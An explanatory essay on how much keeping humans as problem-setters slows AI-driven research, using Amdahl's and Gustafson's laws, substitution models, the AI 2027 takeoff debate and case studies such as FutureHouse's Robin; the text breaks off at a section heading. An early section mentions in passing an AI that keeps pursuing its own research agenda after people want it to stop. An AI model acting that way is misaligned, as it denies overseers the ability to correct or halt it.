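# The Cost of Keeping Humans as Problem-Setters in AI-Accelerated Science

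## What does it mean to keep humans as problem-setters, and what counts as the cost?

AI systems now do much of the work of scientific research, including searching the literature, writing and running code, proving theorems, planning experiments and analysing data. One way to limit how independently they act is to keep people as *problem-setters*, who choose which questions to pursue and state what would count as an answer, while machines do most of the work that follows. This arrangement probably has a cost, since people decide slowly and an AI system can run in many copies at once. Estimates of that cost depend partly on how it is measured and partly on what one counts as a cost.

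### One project in four stages

One example is Robin, a system of language-model agents from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe applying it to dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. The researchers gave Robin the name of the disease. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, proposed a laboratory test for each, and ranked the ten by having a language model compare them in pairs. The top-ranked mechanism involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that clears debris from the eye's light-sensing cells. A drug that made those cells engulf more debris might treat the disease. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers on that idea, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked those too.

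The researchers then tested the top five candidates, replacing the test material Robin had suggested with fluorescent beads that were easier to get, and uploaded the data. Robin's analysis agent processed the data, and Robin suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity and another round of drugs. The team tested ten of these drugs, and the best was ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. Ripasudil raised the cells' uptake 7.5-fold over untreated controls according to the AI's analysis, but 1.75-fold according to the human analysis.

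The project divides into four stages:

- **Problem-setting.** The team picked the disease. It also held the stopping rule, because the cycle of proposals and tests runs until a person is satisfied with a candidate.
- **Hypothesis review**, meaning human judgement of machine-proposed ideas before work on them begins. Here it amounted to reading a ranked list and taking the top of it.
- **Execution**, the work between a stated question and a candidate result. Robin did the reading and the first analysis, and people did the bench work.
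- **Result checking**, which establishes that a finished result is correct, new and an answer to the question asked. The second, human analysis belongs here. So do the preclinical tests and clinical trials that, according to Nature Asia, the proposed treatments would still need.

People worked in all four stages, but only some of that work was problem-setting. Someone had to handle the cells no matter who chose the disease, so the hours spent at the bench reflect the state of laboratory robotics much more than the cost of having humans set the problems.

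The line between a question and a hypothesis is also less firm than the list suggests. When Robin settled on the pigment epithelium, it in a sense chose a narrower question within the one it was given. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, called the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". That seems fair for the mechanism and the drugs, but Robin did not choose the disease. A workable convention is that problem-setting ends where the person stops specifying, and whatever the machine narrows down after that is execution. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), however, in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, split biomedical research into nine tasks, one of which covers both identifying promising problems and formulating testable hypotheses, so an estimate of how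 far AI speeds up that task cannot be read as an estimate for problem-setting alone.

Some AI safety proposals keep humans as problem-setters because an AI that answers the questions people give it needs no research agenda of its own. An agenda is a standing goal, and a system might keep pursuing it after people want it to stop.

### The autonomous baseline

Rodriques and colleagues reported that the whole effort, from conceiving Robin to submitting the paper, took two and a half months, which is very fast for drug research. Comparing this with the usual pace shows what AI added to research that people direct, but not what research would gain if people stopped directing it. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that little is lost by keeping humans as problem-setters.

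The comparison that matters is with an *autonomous baseline*: the same research, with the same models, laboratories, budget and standards of checking, except that AI chooses the questions too. If V_A is the value of the discoveries that the autonomous arrangement would produce over some period, and V_H is the value of those produced with people choosing, then

cost = V_A − V_H.

Under this definition, the cost is negative if people choose better questions than the AI would and the improvement outweighs the time they take.

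The baseline is hard to observe because most systems their makers call autonomous still get their question from a person. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) presents a "fully autonomous" system for machine-learning research. The system establishes the best existing methods for comparison, forms hypotheses, runs experiments and puts its findings through a simulated peer review, all without human intervention. But it starts from a problem that a human expert is meant to supply. In the terms used here, ScientistTwo combines autonomous execution with human problem-setting.

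Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a case closer to the baseline. Agents running on Claude, the company's model, found an enzyme system of still unknown function "with only high-level direction from our scientists". But the laboratory's human founders had already chosen its focus, which includes exploring DNA datasets for uncharacterised protein families. According to MITテクノロジーレビュー's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the search used 950 agents, and some observers object to presenting AI as the discoverer because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. A case like this cannot show what the agents would have looked for without direction, so for now the baseline mostly has to be estimated.

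### Three parts of the cost

The difference between the two arrangements has three parts, and they can move independently.

*Human working hours* are the hours people spend choosing and stating questions instead of doing something else. *Calendar delay* is how much later a discovery arrives because work waited for a decision. *Missed discoveries* are results that the autonomous arrangement would have reached but the human one did not, because people chose worse questions.

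Suppose a team like FutureHouse's takes four weeks to choose its next disease, and its members spend a total of twenty hours on the choice. The twenty hours are the same whatever else is going on, but the delay depends on whether the agents and the laboratory have other work. It could be the full four weeks if they stand idle, or nothing if the previous disease still keeps them busy. Neither the hours nor the delay measures whether the team chose well. It may have picked a disease that no existing drug can help, when an AI would have picked one that a cheap drug treats.

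When a discovery is delayed, the world loses only the use of it in the meantime, but a missed discovery may not arrive for decades. Reducing the delay can also make a miss more likely, because a team that decides in an afternoon may choose a worse problem. 张 (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, cited the Toronto economist Ajay Agrawal's view that asking the question is now the most valuable part of research. If Agrawal is right, the quality of the choice could easily matter more than the hours spent and the delay, whether keeping humans as problem-setters makes that choice better or worse.

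### Why most result checking falls outside

Most of the time people spend verifying AI results should not count as a cost of keeping humans in charge of questions, because they would have to spend it even if an AI chose the questions. For example, the gap between the 7.5-fold and 1.75-fold figures for ripasudil needs explaining before anyone plans a trial, and it would need explaining just as much if Robin, rather than a person, had chosen the disease.

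Correcting an AI system as it works is also help with execution, even when the correction is indispensable. 张 described a Stanford geneticist who gave an AI system, Kosmos, a dataset of 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. It found a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells only after the geneticist pointed this out.

Results are much easier to check in some fields than in others. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can often verify a candidate solution immediately and at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Biomedicine would therefore move more slowly than mathematics whether humans or AI chose the questions, so the gap between the two fields is not evidence about who should choose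 them.

The cost includes any checking that human problem-setting adds. Vague questions are the most likely source of this extra checking. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* points out that scientists often start from an intuitive question that becomes precise only after contact with data. In neuroscience, even "encoding" and "correlation" have several definitions, and the choice among them can change the answer. An AI may therefore return a correct result to a person who then realises that they meant something else. A system working on its own question would also have to settle the definition, but it would not have to go back to a person and wait for them to do it.

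Human problem-setting also does some of the work of sorting results in advance, because someone who asked a question already knows why the answer matters. If AI chose the questions, people would have to work out which of the many unrequested results deserved attention, a job that the same essay calls filtration and distinguishes from validation. It is not obvious whether human problem-setting increases or reduces the total work of checking, and the answer probably varies by field.

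### Degrees of involvement

"Humans set the problems" covers arrangements that differ greatly in how often a person has to decide something. Four degrees are worth keeping apart.

1. **A person sets a field-wide goal once.** Anthropic's enzyme search is roughly of this kind. People said what sort of thing to look for, and the agents decided where to look.
2. **A person chooses each project.** FutureHouse did this when it named a disease, and ScientistTwo's users do it when they supply a problem.
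3. **A person approves each hypothesis.** In the table that Hebenstreit and colleagues drew up, this is how the next level of AI capability works: the AI offers ideas and refinements, and people make the primary decisions. Even at the highest level, where the AI proposes mostly novel hypotheses, the table allows that final acceptance may still need a human check.
4. **A person approves each experiment.** Zitnik describes a future in which scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

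The Robin project shows how the count grows. It involved one choice of disease, two selections from lists of drugs and three rounds of laboratory work. Ghareeb and colleagues also had Robin generate hypotheses for ten more diseases. If people set problems only at the project level, they had to name those ten diseases. If they had also wanted to approve every hypothesis, someone would have had to read ten more sets of proposals.

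Setting a goal and choosing projects are problem-setting in the strict sense. Approving hypotheses or experiments is additional review, which a laboratory could drop while people still chose the questions. Much of the writing on the subject does not specify which of these roles people would keep. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Robin and Co-Scientist, a comparable system from Google, both emphasised that a scientist would always be in the loop, which could describe any of the four roles. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey that ranks systems by their autonomy at each stage of research, expect people to remain "central to problem framing", which could mean making one decision a decade or several a day.

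### How long scientists took to choose before AI

Researchers rarely discuss how they choose problems, and the two best-known guides to choosing them are based on experienced scientists' advice, not measurements. *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (Alon, 2009) recommends comparing problems by feasibility, such as the expected time to finish, and by interest, meaning the expected increase in knowledge. A scientist can then discard any problem that another problem beats on both. The remaining problems form a frontier, and the best choice among them depends on the scientist. A new graduate student needs a problem easy enough to bring early encouragement, while the head of a new laboratory may want a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects.

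New students and postdocs in Alon's laboratory may not commit to a problem until they have spent three months reading, discussing and planning. Alon argues that a typical project takes years even when it looks like it will take months, so a week spent choosing can save months or years later.

Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, teaches a course on the same skill and published a framework for it, *Problem choice and decision trees in science and engineering*, in *Cell* in April 2024. In Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), he said that people typically rush their choice of problem, and he encouraged students to take months over it.

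These recommendations give a rough estimate of how much of a project went into choosing the problem. Three months of choosing is 11% of the total time if the work then takes two years, and 6% if it takes four. In practice the share was probably much lower, since both scientists were arguing against haste. Alon lists taking the first problem that comes to mind as a common mistake. A student who spent a week choosing and two years on the work would have spent about 1% of the time choosing. AI could also speed up part of Alon's three months, since much of that time goes to reading, and Robin processed several hundred papers for a single disease.

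Researchers also kept choosing problems after the work began. Alon describes projects in which researchers aim for an answer B, go through a stretch where experiments fail and every assumption looks wrong, and then find a different problem, C, which may be more interesting and more feasible than B. Fischbach makes a related point in describing the practice of anything as "90% doing and 10% switching to a different mode and updating your approach", though the percentages are figurative and the remark is more about revising the approach than replacing the question. A person who sets the question at the start should expect to revisit it before the project ends.

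Alon's case for patience also rests on slow execution. If a badly chosen project wastes three weeks of machine time instead of three years of a student's time, a laboratory can choose faster and try several projects. Where each test still takes months of bench work or a clinical trial, his argument still holds. But as the rest of a project gets shorter, choosing slowly takes up a larger share of it. If Alon's three months of choosing came before the two and a half months that Robin took, which included building the software, the choice would account for 55% of the total. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, expresses this effect as an exact limit on the overall speedup.

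## What limit does Amdahl's law set when one step of research stays human?

Amdahl's law began as an argument about computers. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that joining many processors together would bring only modest gains, though some engineers expected large ones. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were data-management housekeeping, which apparently had to run one step at a time. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share, but that any machine was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Extra processors would speed up only the rest of the work. If a fifth of the work cannot go faster, the whole can never run more than five times faster, and Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

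The paper contained no equation, but the formula now named after Amdahl takes only a few lines to derive and applies to research as well as to computers.

### The cap on a whole project

Suppose a project took one unit of time before AI. The human share, h, is the fraction of that time that went into steps that will stay at human speed, which here means problem-setting. The rest, 1 − h, is execution, and AI makes it s times faster. The project now takes h + (1 − h)/s, so

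overall speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

As s grows, the execution term shrinks towards zero while h stays where it was. The overall speedup therefore never exceeds 1/h.

If h = 2%, which is about two weeks of choosing a problem in a two-year project, the project can go at most 50 times faster. The cap is about 100 for the hasty student who spends a week choosing (1%), and about 9 for someone who spends the three months Alon recommends (11%).

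When humans set the problems and AI accelerates almost everything else, the small part that stays slow limits the overall speedup. The gains are still much larger than in the case people often use Amdahl's law to describe, where only one small task gets faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20% of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.235, and even infinite speed would give 1.25.

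### The slowdown against the autonomous baseline

The cap compares research today with research before AI, but the right comparison for the cost of human problem-setting is the autonomous baseline. If AI there chooses questions s times faster than people did, the whole project takes 1/s. Dividing one duration by the other gives

slowdown = (h + (1 − h)/s) ÷ (1/s) = 1 − h + hs.

For a two-year project with h = 2%, the numbers look like this:

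| Speedup of execution (s) | Days with humans choosing | Days in the autonomous baseline | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 73 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 22 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.7 | 21 |

The same human step therefore adds proportionally more to a project's duration as execution gets faster. When execution is ten times faster, human choice adds 18% to the duration, which a laboratory might hardly notice when its projects already run more than eight times faster than before. When execution is a thousand times faster, the project takes 21 times as long as it would without people.

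The delay in days, however, barely changes, even though the length of the rest of the project does. Human choice adds about 13 days in the first row and between 14 and 15 in the other two. In the last row, it makes the project twenty-one times slower, which is a delay of about two weeks. Whether the ratio or the number of days matters more depends on what the result is for. Someone waiting for a single drug candidate loses two weeks. In a line of research where each question depends on the previous answer, the delay recurs with every question, and fifty questions would take about two years instead of five weeks.

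Human choice doubles a project's duration, compared with speeding up choice as much as execution, when s = 1 + 1/h. That is a 51-fold speedup of execution for h = 2%, but only about tenfold for someone who spends 11% of the project choosing.

The formula treats h as fixed, but AI can help people choose faster, for example by doing the reading. If that help cuts the two weeks to one, the slowdown at s = 100 falls from 2.98 to 1.98. Amdahl similarly concluded that effort to increase a computer's parallel speed is wasted without nearly equal gains in sequential speed. A laboratory that keeps people in charge of questions should therefore give more priority to tools for choosing as its execution gets faster. The formula also assumes that AI choosing questions itself would speed up that step as much as it speeds up the others. If AI needed longer to choose well, the autonomous baseline would be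 slower, and the slowdown from human choice would be smaller.

### A step that nobody can speed up

Cells take time to grow and patients take time to respond to treatment, no matter who asked the question. Let p be the share of the original project that nobody can accelerate. With people choosing, the project takes h + p + (1 − h − p)/s. In the autonomous baseline it takes p + (1 − p)/s. The slowdown is now

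(h + p + (1 − h − p)/s) / (p + (1 − p)/s).

With h = 2%, p = 30% and s = 100, this comes to 1.06. Human problem-setting adds about 6% to the duration, whereas it nearly tripled the duration when there was no physical share.

The two-year project now takes 239 days with people choosing and 224 days without them. People still add about two weeks, but the autonomous project can no longer shrink to a week, because 219 of its days are physical work that stays the same length. However fast execution becomes, the slowdown cannot exceed 1 + h/p, which is 1.067 here. The slowdown therefore depends mostly on how long people take to choose relative to the length of the physical work, and hardly at all on the speed of the AI.

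This delay is small because the field is slow. Even the autonomous project runs only 3.3 times faster than it did before AI, so people have little acceleration to hold back. The delay would matter more if laboratories shortened the physical work. If p fell from 30% to 3% and nothing else changed, human problem-setting would add about 50% to the project's duration.

Human result checking, which both arrangements need, enters the arithmetic in the same way as physical work. In a purely computational field where people spend 5% of the original project's time checking the result, with h = 2% and s = 100, human problem-setting would slow research by a factor of 1.33, compared with 2.98 without the checking. The slowdown is smaller because checking takes up much of the time in both arrangements, and it would grow if checking became faster.

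### When the amount of work grows

Amdahl's formula assumes that the size of the project is fixed. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) objected that people with faster computers usually run a bigger calculation, with a finer grid or more time steps, and wait about as long as before. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson and colleagues ran three practical programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Serial work made up between 0.4% and 0.8% of these programs. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for such programs, but the measured speedups were between 1,016 and 1,021.

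The explanation is that the parallel part of each program grew with the machine, while the serial part, such as loading the program, did not. Suppose the serial part takes a share h′ of the time on the *new* machine, which has N processors. A single processor would need h′ + (1 − h′)N to do the same enlarged job, so

scaled speedup = h′ + (1 − h′)N.

This rises in a straight line as N grows and has no cap.

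For research, with s in place of N, setting h′ = 2% and s = 100 gives a scaled speedup of 98, compared with 34 under Amdahl's law. The autonomous baseline would reach 100, so human problem-setting reduces the speedup by only about 2%. This figure assumes that a person spends two weeks choosing a question and that AI systems then work on that one question for the rest of the two years, doing what would once have been nearly 200 years of execution.

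Some questions can absorb that much work. Anthropic's enzyme search, for example, could presumably have used more than its 950 agents and more DNA data. But the question of whether a particular theorem is true can't expand like this, because the work ends when someone proves it. Gustafson's formula also measures work done, not discoveries made, and a hundred times more searching in one place may well produce much less than a hundred times as many discoveries.

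Gustafson's argument assumes that the human part of the work stays the same size while the machine part grows. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that it usually won't. Liang models a task as a long series of small decisions. Some fraction of them are novel, meaning that the AI cannot predict what the person wants, so they need human input. A task with twice as many decisions then needs twice as much human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the task. In this model, faster AI lets people take on more routine problems at once, as in Gustafson's argument, but doesn't help them finish frontier problems much faster.

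Liang's simulations separate the human effort of directing an agent from the effort of checking its work. When 30% of decisions are novel, a weaker agent needs 0.84 units of human effort per decision and a more capable one needs 0.36. Specifying what the person wants takes 0.30 units in both cases, so the whole saving comes from checking and correction. Specification rises from about a third of the human effort to more than four fifths. As Liang acknowledges, this result follows from the model's assumptions, because the simulation keeps the novel fraction at 30% however good the agent gets.

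That assumption could fail. One high-level instruction can settle many smaller decisions, although Liang expects this to reduce human effort by only a constant factor, or not much more. If an agent learned what the person wanted as it worked, human effort might grow only with the logarithm of the task's length.

Many of Liang's novel decisions would also count as execution in the terms used here, since problem-setting ends where the person stops specifying. Someone who states a question and accepts the AI's judgement on the details is close to Gustafson's case. If they want to settle every unclear detail themselves, they are in Liang's case, and a bigger project means more human work.

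### When more execution makes up for less direction

Amdahl's law also assumes that execution cannot replace direction, but sometimes it can. If testing a disease takes a day of machine time, a team might test all ten candidate diseases instead of working out which is most promising.

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Let D be the amount of human direction and X the amount of execution, both equal to 1 before AI, and let a be the weight on direction. Then

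output = [aD^ρ + (1 − a)X^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ or σ is lower, the scarcer input limits total output more.

If ρ = −1 and direction stays at 1, the expression becomes 1/(a + (1 − a)/X), which is Amdahl's law with a in place of h. If ρ = 0, it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, D^a × X^(1−a), which has no ceiling. The table shows the results when direction has a weight of 10% and execution grows 100-fold. The autonomous baseline, in which direction also grows 100-fold, reaches 100 for every value of ρ.

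| ρ | Output | Slowdown against the baseline | Ceiling with unlimited execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl) | 9.2 | 10.9 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 28 | 3.6 | 100 |
| −0.2 | 49 | 2.0 | 100,000 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 63 | 1.6 | none |

If the team now halves the direction it provides, 8% more execution makes up for the loss in the Cobb–Douglas case. In the Amdahl case, output falls from 9.2 to 4.8, and no amount of execution can raise it above 5.

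The ten diseases suggest that ρ for research is fairly close to zero, at least for choosing among candidates that somebody has already listed. But problem-setting also includes stating what would count as an answer, which extra computing doesn't supply. It's plausible that computing substitutes well for people in the first task and badly in the second, in which case a single ρ for both would be misleading.

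The available estimates don't settle the question because they cover other pairs of inputs, mostly cognitive labour and computing power (compute) in AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. With equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited AI labour could at most double the pace of progress if ρ were −1, but could raise it a hundredfold if ρ were −0.15.

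Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that these estimates carry over. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change means extrapolating far beyond the data. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to suit their new mix of inputs. Both points apply to direction and execution too. A laboratory with a thousand times more execution would probably stop organising its work around one carefully chosen project at a time.

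Amdahl's law gives a much smaller speedup than a Cobb–Douglas function with the same weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a Cobb–Douglas function to combine cognitive and physical research inputs, with a weight of 0.7 on the cognitive side because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. A 100-fold increase in cognitive work then speeds up research about 25 times. Under Amdahl's law, with 70% of the work cognitive and 30% physical, the same increase speeds up research only 3.3 times.

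Direct evidence from AI companies on whether labour can replace compute is contradictory. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate σ, which measures how easily one substitutes for the other. When they measured compute directly, σ was 2.58, meaning that the two replace each other easily. But σ was about zero when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, meaning that more labour achieves nothing without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. If the data can't settle the question for compute, which has measurable prices and quantities, a confident estimate for research direction is probably a long way off.

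*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) comes closest to the present question because it divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. Unlike Amdahl's law, its model lets researchers move to the human-only tasks when AI takes over their other work. With 2% of tasks reserved for humans and unlimited AI labour, the ceiling is 50 times the staff's unaided output if tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (σ = 0). It is about 23,000 times at Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, which comes from an existing economic model of AI automation. These ceilings apply to problem-setting only if a larger group of people produces proportionally more good direction, which seems reasonable for many separate questions but doubtful for a single hard one.

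Even a high ceiling matters in the long run. In Tadepalli's model, ideas get harder to find, so AI progress can keep accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware only if the human-only share of tasks keeps shrinking. A rule that permanently reserved some tasks for people would stop that share from shrinking, so the acceleration would eventually end, though perhaps only after an enormous gain.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

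The best-known argument about Amdahl's law and AI research concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of its supporting documents, estimates how much faster AI software would improve at each stage than with humans alone. Its guesses are 5 times with a "superhuman coder", 25 times with a "superhuman AI researcher", 250 times with an AI vastly better than the best human researchers, and 2,000 times with superintelligence.

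In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software engineer Steve Newman argued that the AI 2027 forecast, which compresses more than a century of human work into a few years, is possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the process. Under Amdahl's formula, a 250-fold speedup is possible only if at most 0.4% of the original work stays at its old speed. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the limit is 0.05%. Newman doubted that AI development could meet this condition because it involves so many kinds of work, including collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs.

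Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection by imagining an AI that cannot help carry out experiments, which take half of researchers' time, but is far better than people at choosing them. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of two, but progress would speed up by more than that if the AI chose experiments that were each worth several times more, because the quality of the choice multiplies the value of everything that follows. Newman replied that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each activity, and that AI would probably learn to choose experiments well only after it had learned to carry them out.

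The multiplication argument seems right, and it also applies to human problem-setters. If people chose questions worth three times as much as the ones AI would choose, that would offset the 2.98-fold slowdown in the earlier example. If AI chose better questions, the loss would be greater than the slowdown formula gives. Differences of this size are conceivable. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a company staffed entirely by its best researchers with one staffed by its median researchers. The median answer was that better choice of experiments alone would make progress 3.25 times faster. However, this was an informal survey of their friends, and it compared people with other people rather than with AI.

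In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a more basic objection. The forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, only faster and in many copies, so it has no weak task left to act as a bottleneck. Greenblatt used pure mathematics as a test case. Mathematics also involves many different activities, but a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at a thousand times human speed, would surely make progress more than a thousand times faster. Greenblatt thought the real limit on AI research would be compute, and that an argument for a bottleneck had to be about compute.

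Newman illustrated the objection by supposing that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and that AI provides little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster. Greenblatt answered that an AI only as good as a human at those ten would still do them 30 times faster, which raises the limit to 3,000. Newman replied that speed and numbers don't help with a task that AI does badly. If AI systems chose experiments poorly, having many very fast ones might not help much, and people might still have to choose.

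Newman then conceded most of the point, writing that the Amdahl argument depended mainly on "my misunderstanding of the milestones". Newman had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, not a system that can do everything involved in building better models. In a follow-up post, Newman withdrew the expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. But such broad milestones might take longer to reach. Newman still found the largest speedups hard to believe, but allowed that this could be a failure of intuition, and wanted someone to write down everything that goes into making a new model.

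Greenblatt's reply does not work for human problem-setting because it depends on AI doing every task, and here one task is deliberately kept for people. The copied mathematicians would finish each question and then wait for the next. If people's share of the original work were 2%, the overall speedup could not exceed 50-fold. That allows the forecast's 25-fold speedup but not the 250-fold one, unless additional execution could substitute for some of the human direction.

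The effect of this limit depends on which choices people keep. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's account of the superhuman coder, human scientists still direct the research and AI writes the code about 100 times faster, yet they guess that overall progress is only about 5 times faster. Their guess rises to 25 times once AI does all the research work, including choosing the experiments. Human problem-setting explains at most part of that fivefold gap, because the more advanced AI also analyses results faster and exercises better judgement. If people chose only the overall question and left the choice of experiments to the AI, they would keep much of the gain.

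Greenblatt's point about compute also suggests that human choice slows research by a smaller factor. If experiments have to wait for a fixed supply of chips, that waiting time acts like the physical share p and slows the autonomous baseline too. People could choose the next question during the wait, so their two weeks might add nothing to the total. Amdahl's formula leaves out this overlap because it adds up the steps as if they ran one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that the duration of real work depends on which tasks have to wait for others and when people are available.

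## Why does the delay depend on how often humans must decide?

Amdahl's law accounts for the time a human step takes, but projects also wait for people who are busy with something else. A ten-minute decision can hold up a project for a day if the person making it is asleep, teaching or in meetings. A few hours of human work can therefore cause a long delay if the work is spread over many separate decisions.

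### A chain of thirty projects

Suppose a line of research has 30 projects, and the question for each depends on the result of the one before. The machine work takes an hour per project. If AI also chooses the questions almost instantly, the chain takes 30 hours, or 1.25 days. If each project first waits a day for a person to choose its question, the chain takes 30 × 25 = 750 hours, or about 31 days.

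The person spends only five hours of that month on the 30 decisions, at ten minutes each. If someone made each decision as soon as it came up, the whole chain would take 35 hours. Nearly all of the delay is latency, the time before someone gets to a decision.

If each of n projects takes time r and each of k decisions adds a wait of w, the total time is nr + kw. The table gives this total in days for a wait of one day per decision.

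| Human decisions in the chain | One-hour projects | One-week projects |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.25 | 240 |
| 6 | 7.25 | 216 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 211 |
| None (autonomous baseline) | 1.25 | 210 |

If each project takes an hour, having a person decide at every step makes the chain of projects 25 times longer, while having them set a goal at the start adds one day. If each project takes a week, even deciding at every step makes the chain only 14% longer.

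An AI system can avoid some of the waiting by asking before it needs the answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent missing information can ask for it, search old records, or do work that doesn't need it. Agents with more independent work left can do better by asking sooner, because the person can answer while the agents work. A policy that accounted for how tasks delay one another reduced a combined measure of delay, searching and interruptions by 18–31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

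Asking for the next question early saves little time in the chain of one-hour projects. Even if the agent asked as soon as a run began, it would save one hour in every 25. With one-week projects, asking a day before the end would eliminate the wait, if the person could choose the next question from partial results.

### Choosing questions in advance

If the next question doesn't depend on the last result, a backlog of questions removes the wait. A person who checks in once a day can leave a list of 24 questions, and a machine that takes an hour on each will never be idle. The limit is then how fast people can supply questions. If each question takes a person ten minutes to set, 24 questions take four hours, so one person could keep perhaps two machines busy. Fields that have built up a stock of questions over many years, such as the open problems in mathematics, can run many more machines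 for a while.

A laboratory can also keep its machines busy by running many chains at once. In the example, each chain uses a machine for one hour in every 25, so one machine could serve 25 chains without a break. The laboratory would then produce as many results as the machine can deliver, but each chain would still take a month.

When the next question does depend on the last result, a person can still write questions in advance for each possible outcome. If every project ends in a yes or a no, planning five projects ahead takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 questions, and the machine will use five of them. The chain of 30 then needs six waits instead of 30 and takes about a week, but the person has to write 186 questions instead of 30. The plan would also fail if a project produced a result that nobody foresaw.

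*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) analyzes how much a decision-maker loses by deciding in batches. Its main example is a clinical trial of two treatments, in which patients arrive in batches and doctors can change course only between batches. The loss, called regret, is the shortfall compared with giving everyone the better treatment. If doctors could change course after every patient, the worst-case regret for T patients would grow roughly as T^(1/2). With M batches, it grows roughly as T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). For 10,000 patients, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that gives 464 with two batches, 193 with three and 136 with four, compared with 100 for a decision after every patient. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result to any number of treatments.

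In these models, four well-timed decisions do nearly as well as 10,000, which is good news for human problem-setters. However, the list of treatments is fixed from the start, whereas researchers often think of new questions after seeing a result.

Whether batches help also depends on how slow the person is. Slautin and Kalinin (2026), in *Sequential versus Manifold Bayesian Optimization under Realistic Experimental Time Constraints*, simulated a search through alloy compositions, choosing either one composition at a time or 15 at once. Choosing one at a time gave better results when batches saved no time, because each choice could use everything learned so far. Batches gave better results when they cut the time per sample to 30% of what it took one at a time, but not when they cut it only to about 70%.

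In that simulation, batches save time because the laboratory makes all 15 samples at once. A single human decision covering 15 experiments saves time in the same way. If each run takes an hour and each decision takes a day, 15 experiments take 39 hours as a batch and 375 hours one at a time, a ratio of 0.10, so batching should be clearly better. If each decision took half an hour, the ratio would be 0.69, and there would be little reason to batch.

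Systems in which AI makes the choices show a similar trade-off. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that looks for surprising patterns in datasets. When it chose experiments five at a time, it ran 500 in about eight hours, roughly the time it took to run 100 one by one, with no loss in the number of distinct surprises. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three AI laboratories in parallel wrote 120 papers to reach an accuracy of 79.8%, while one laboratory alone wrote 40 to reach 78.2%. The parallel version cost about three times as much, partly because the laboratories sometimes duplicated each other's work. Wasting machine work in this way may be acceptable if it avoids a month of waiting.

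People already choose research ideas in batches when an AI system supplies them. According to *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), researchers using Sakana's automated research system picked three promising ideas from 40 AI-generated ones. One round of selection started three projects, but somebody had to consider all 40 ideas.

### When proposals queue for review

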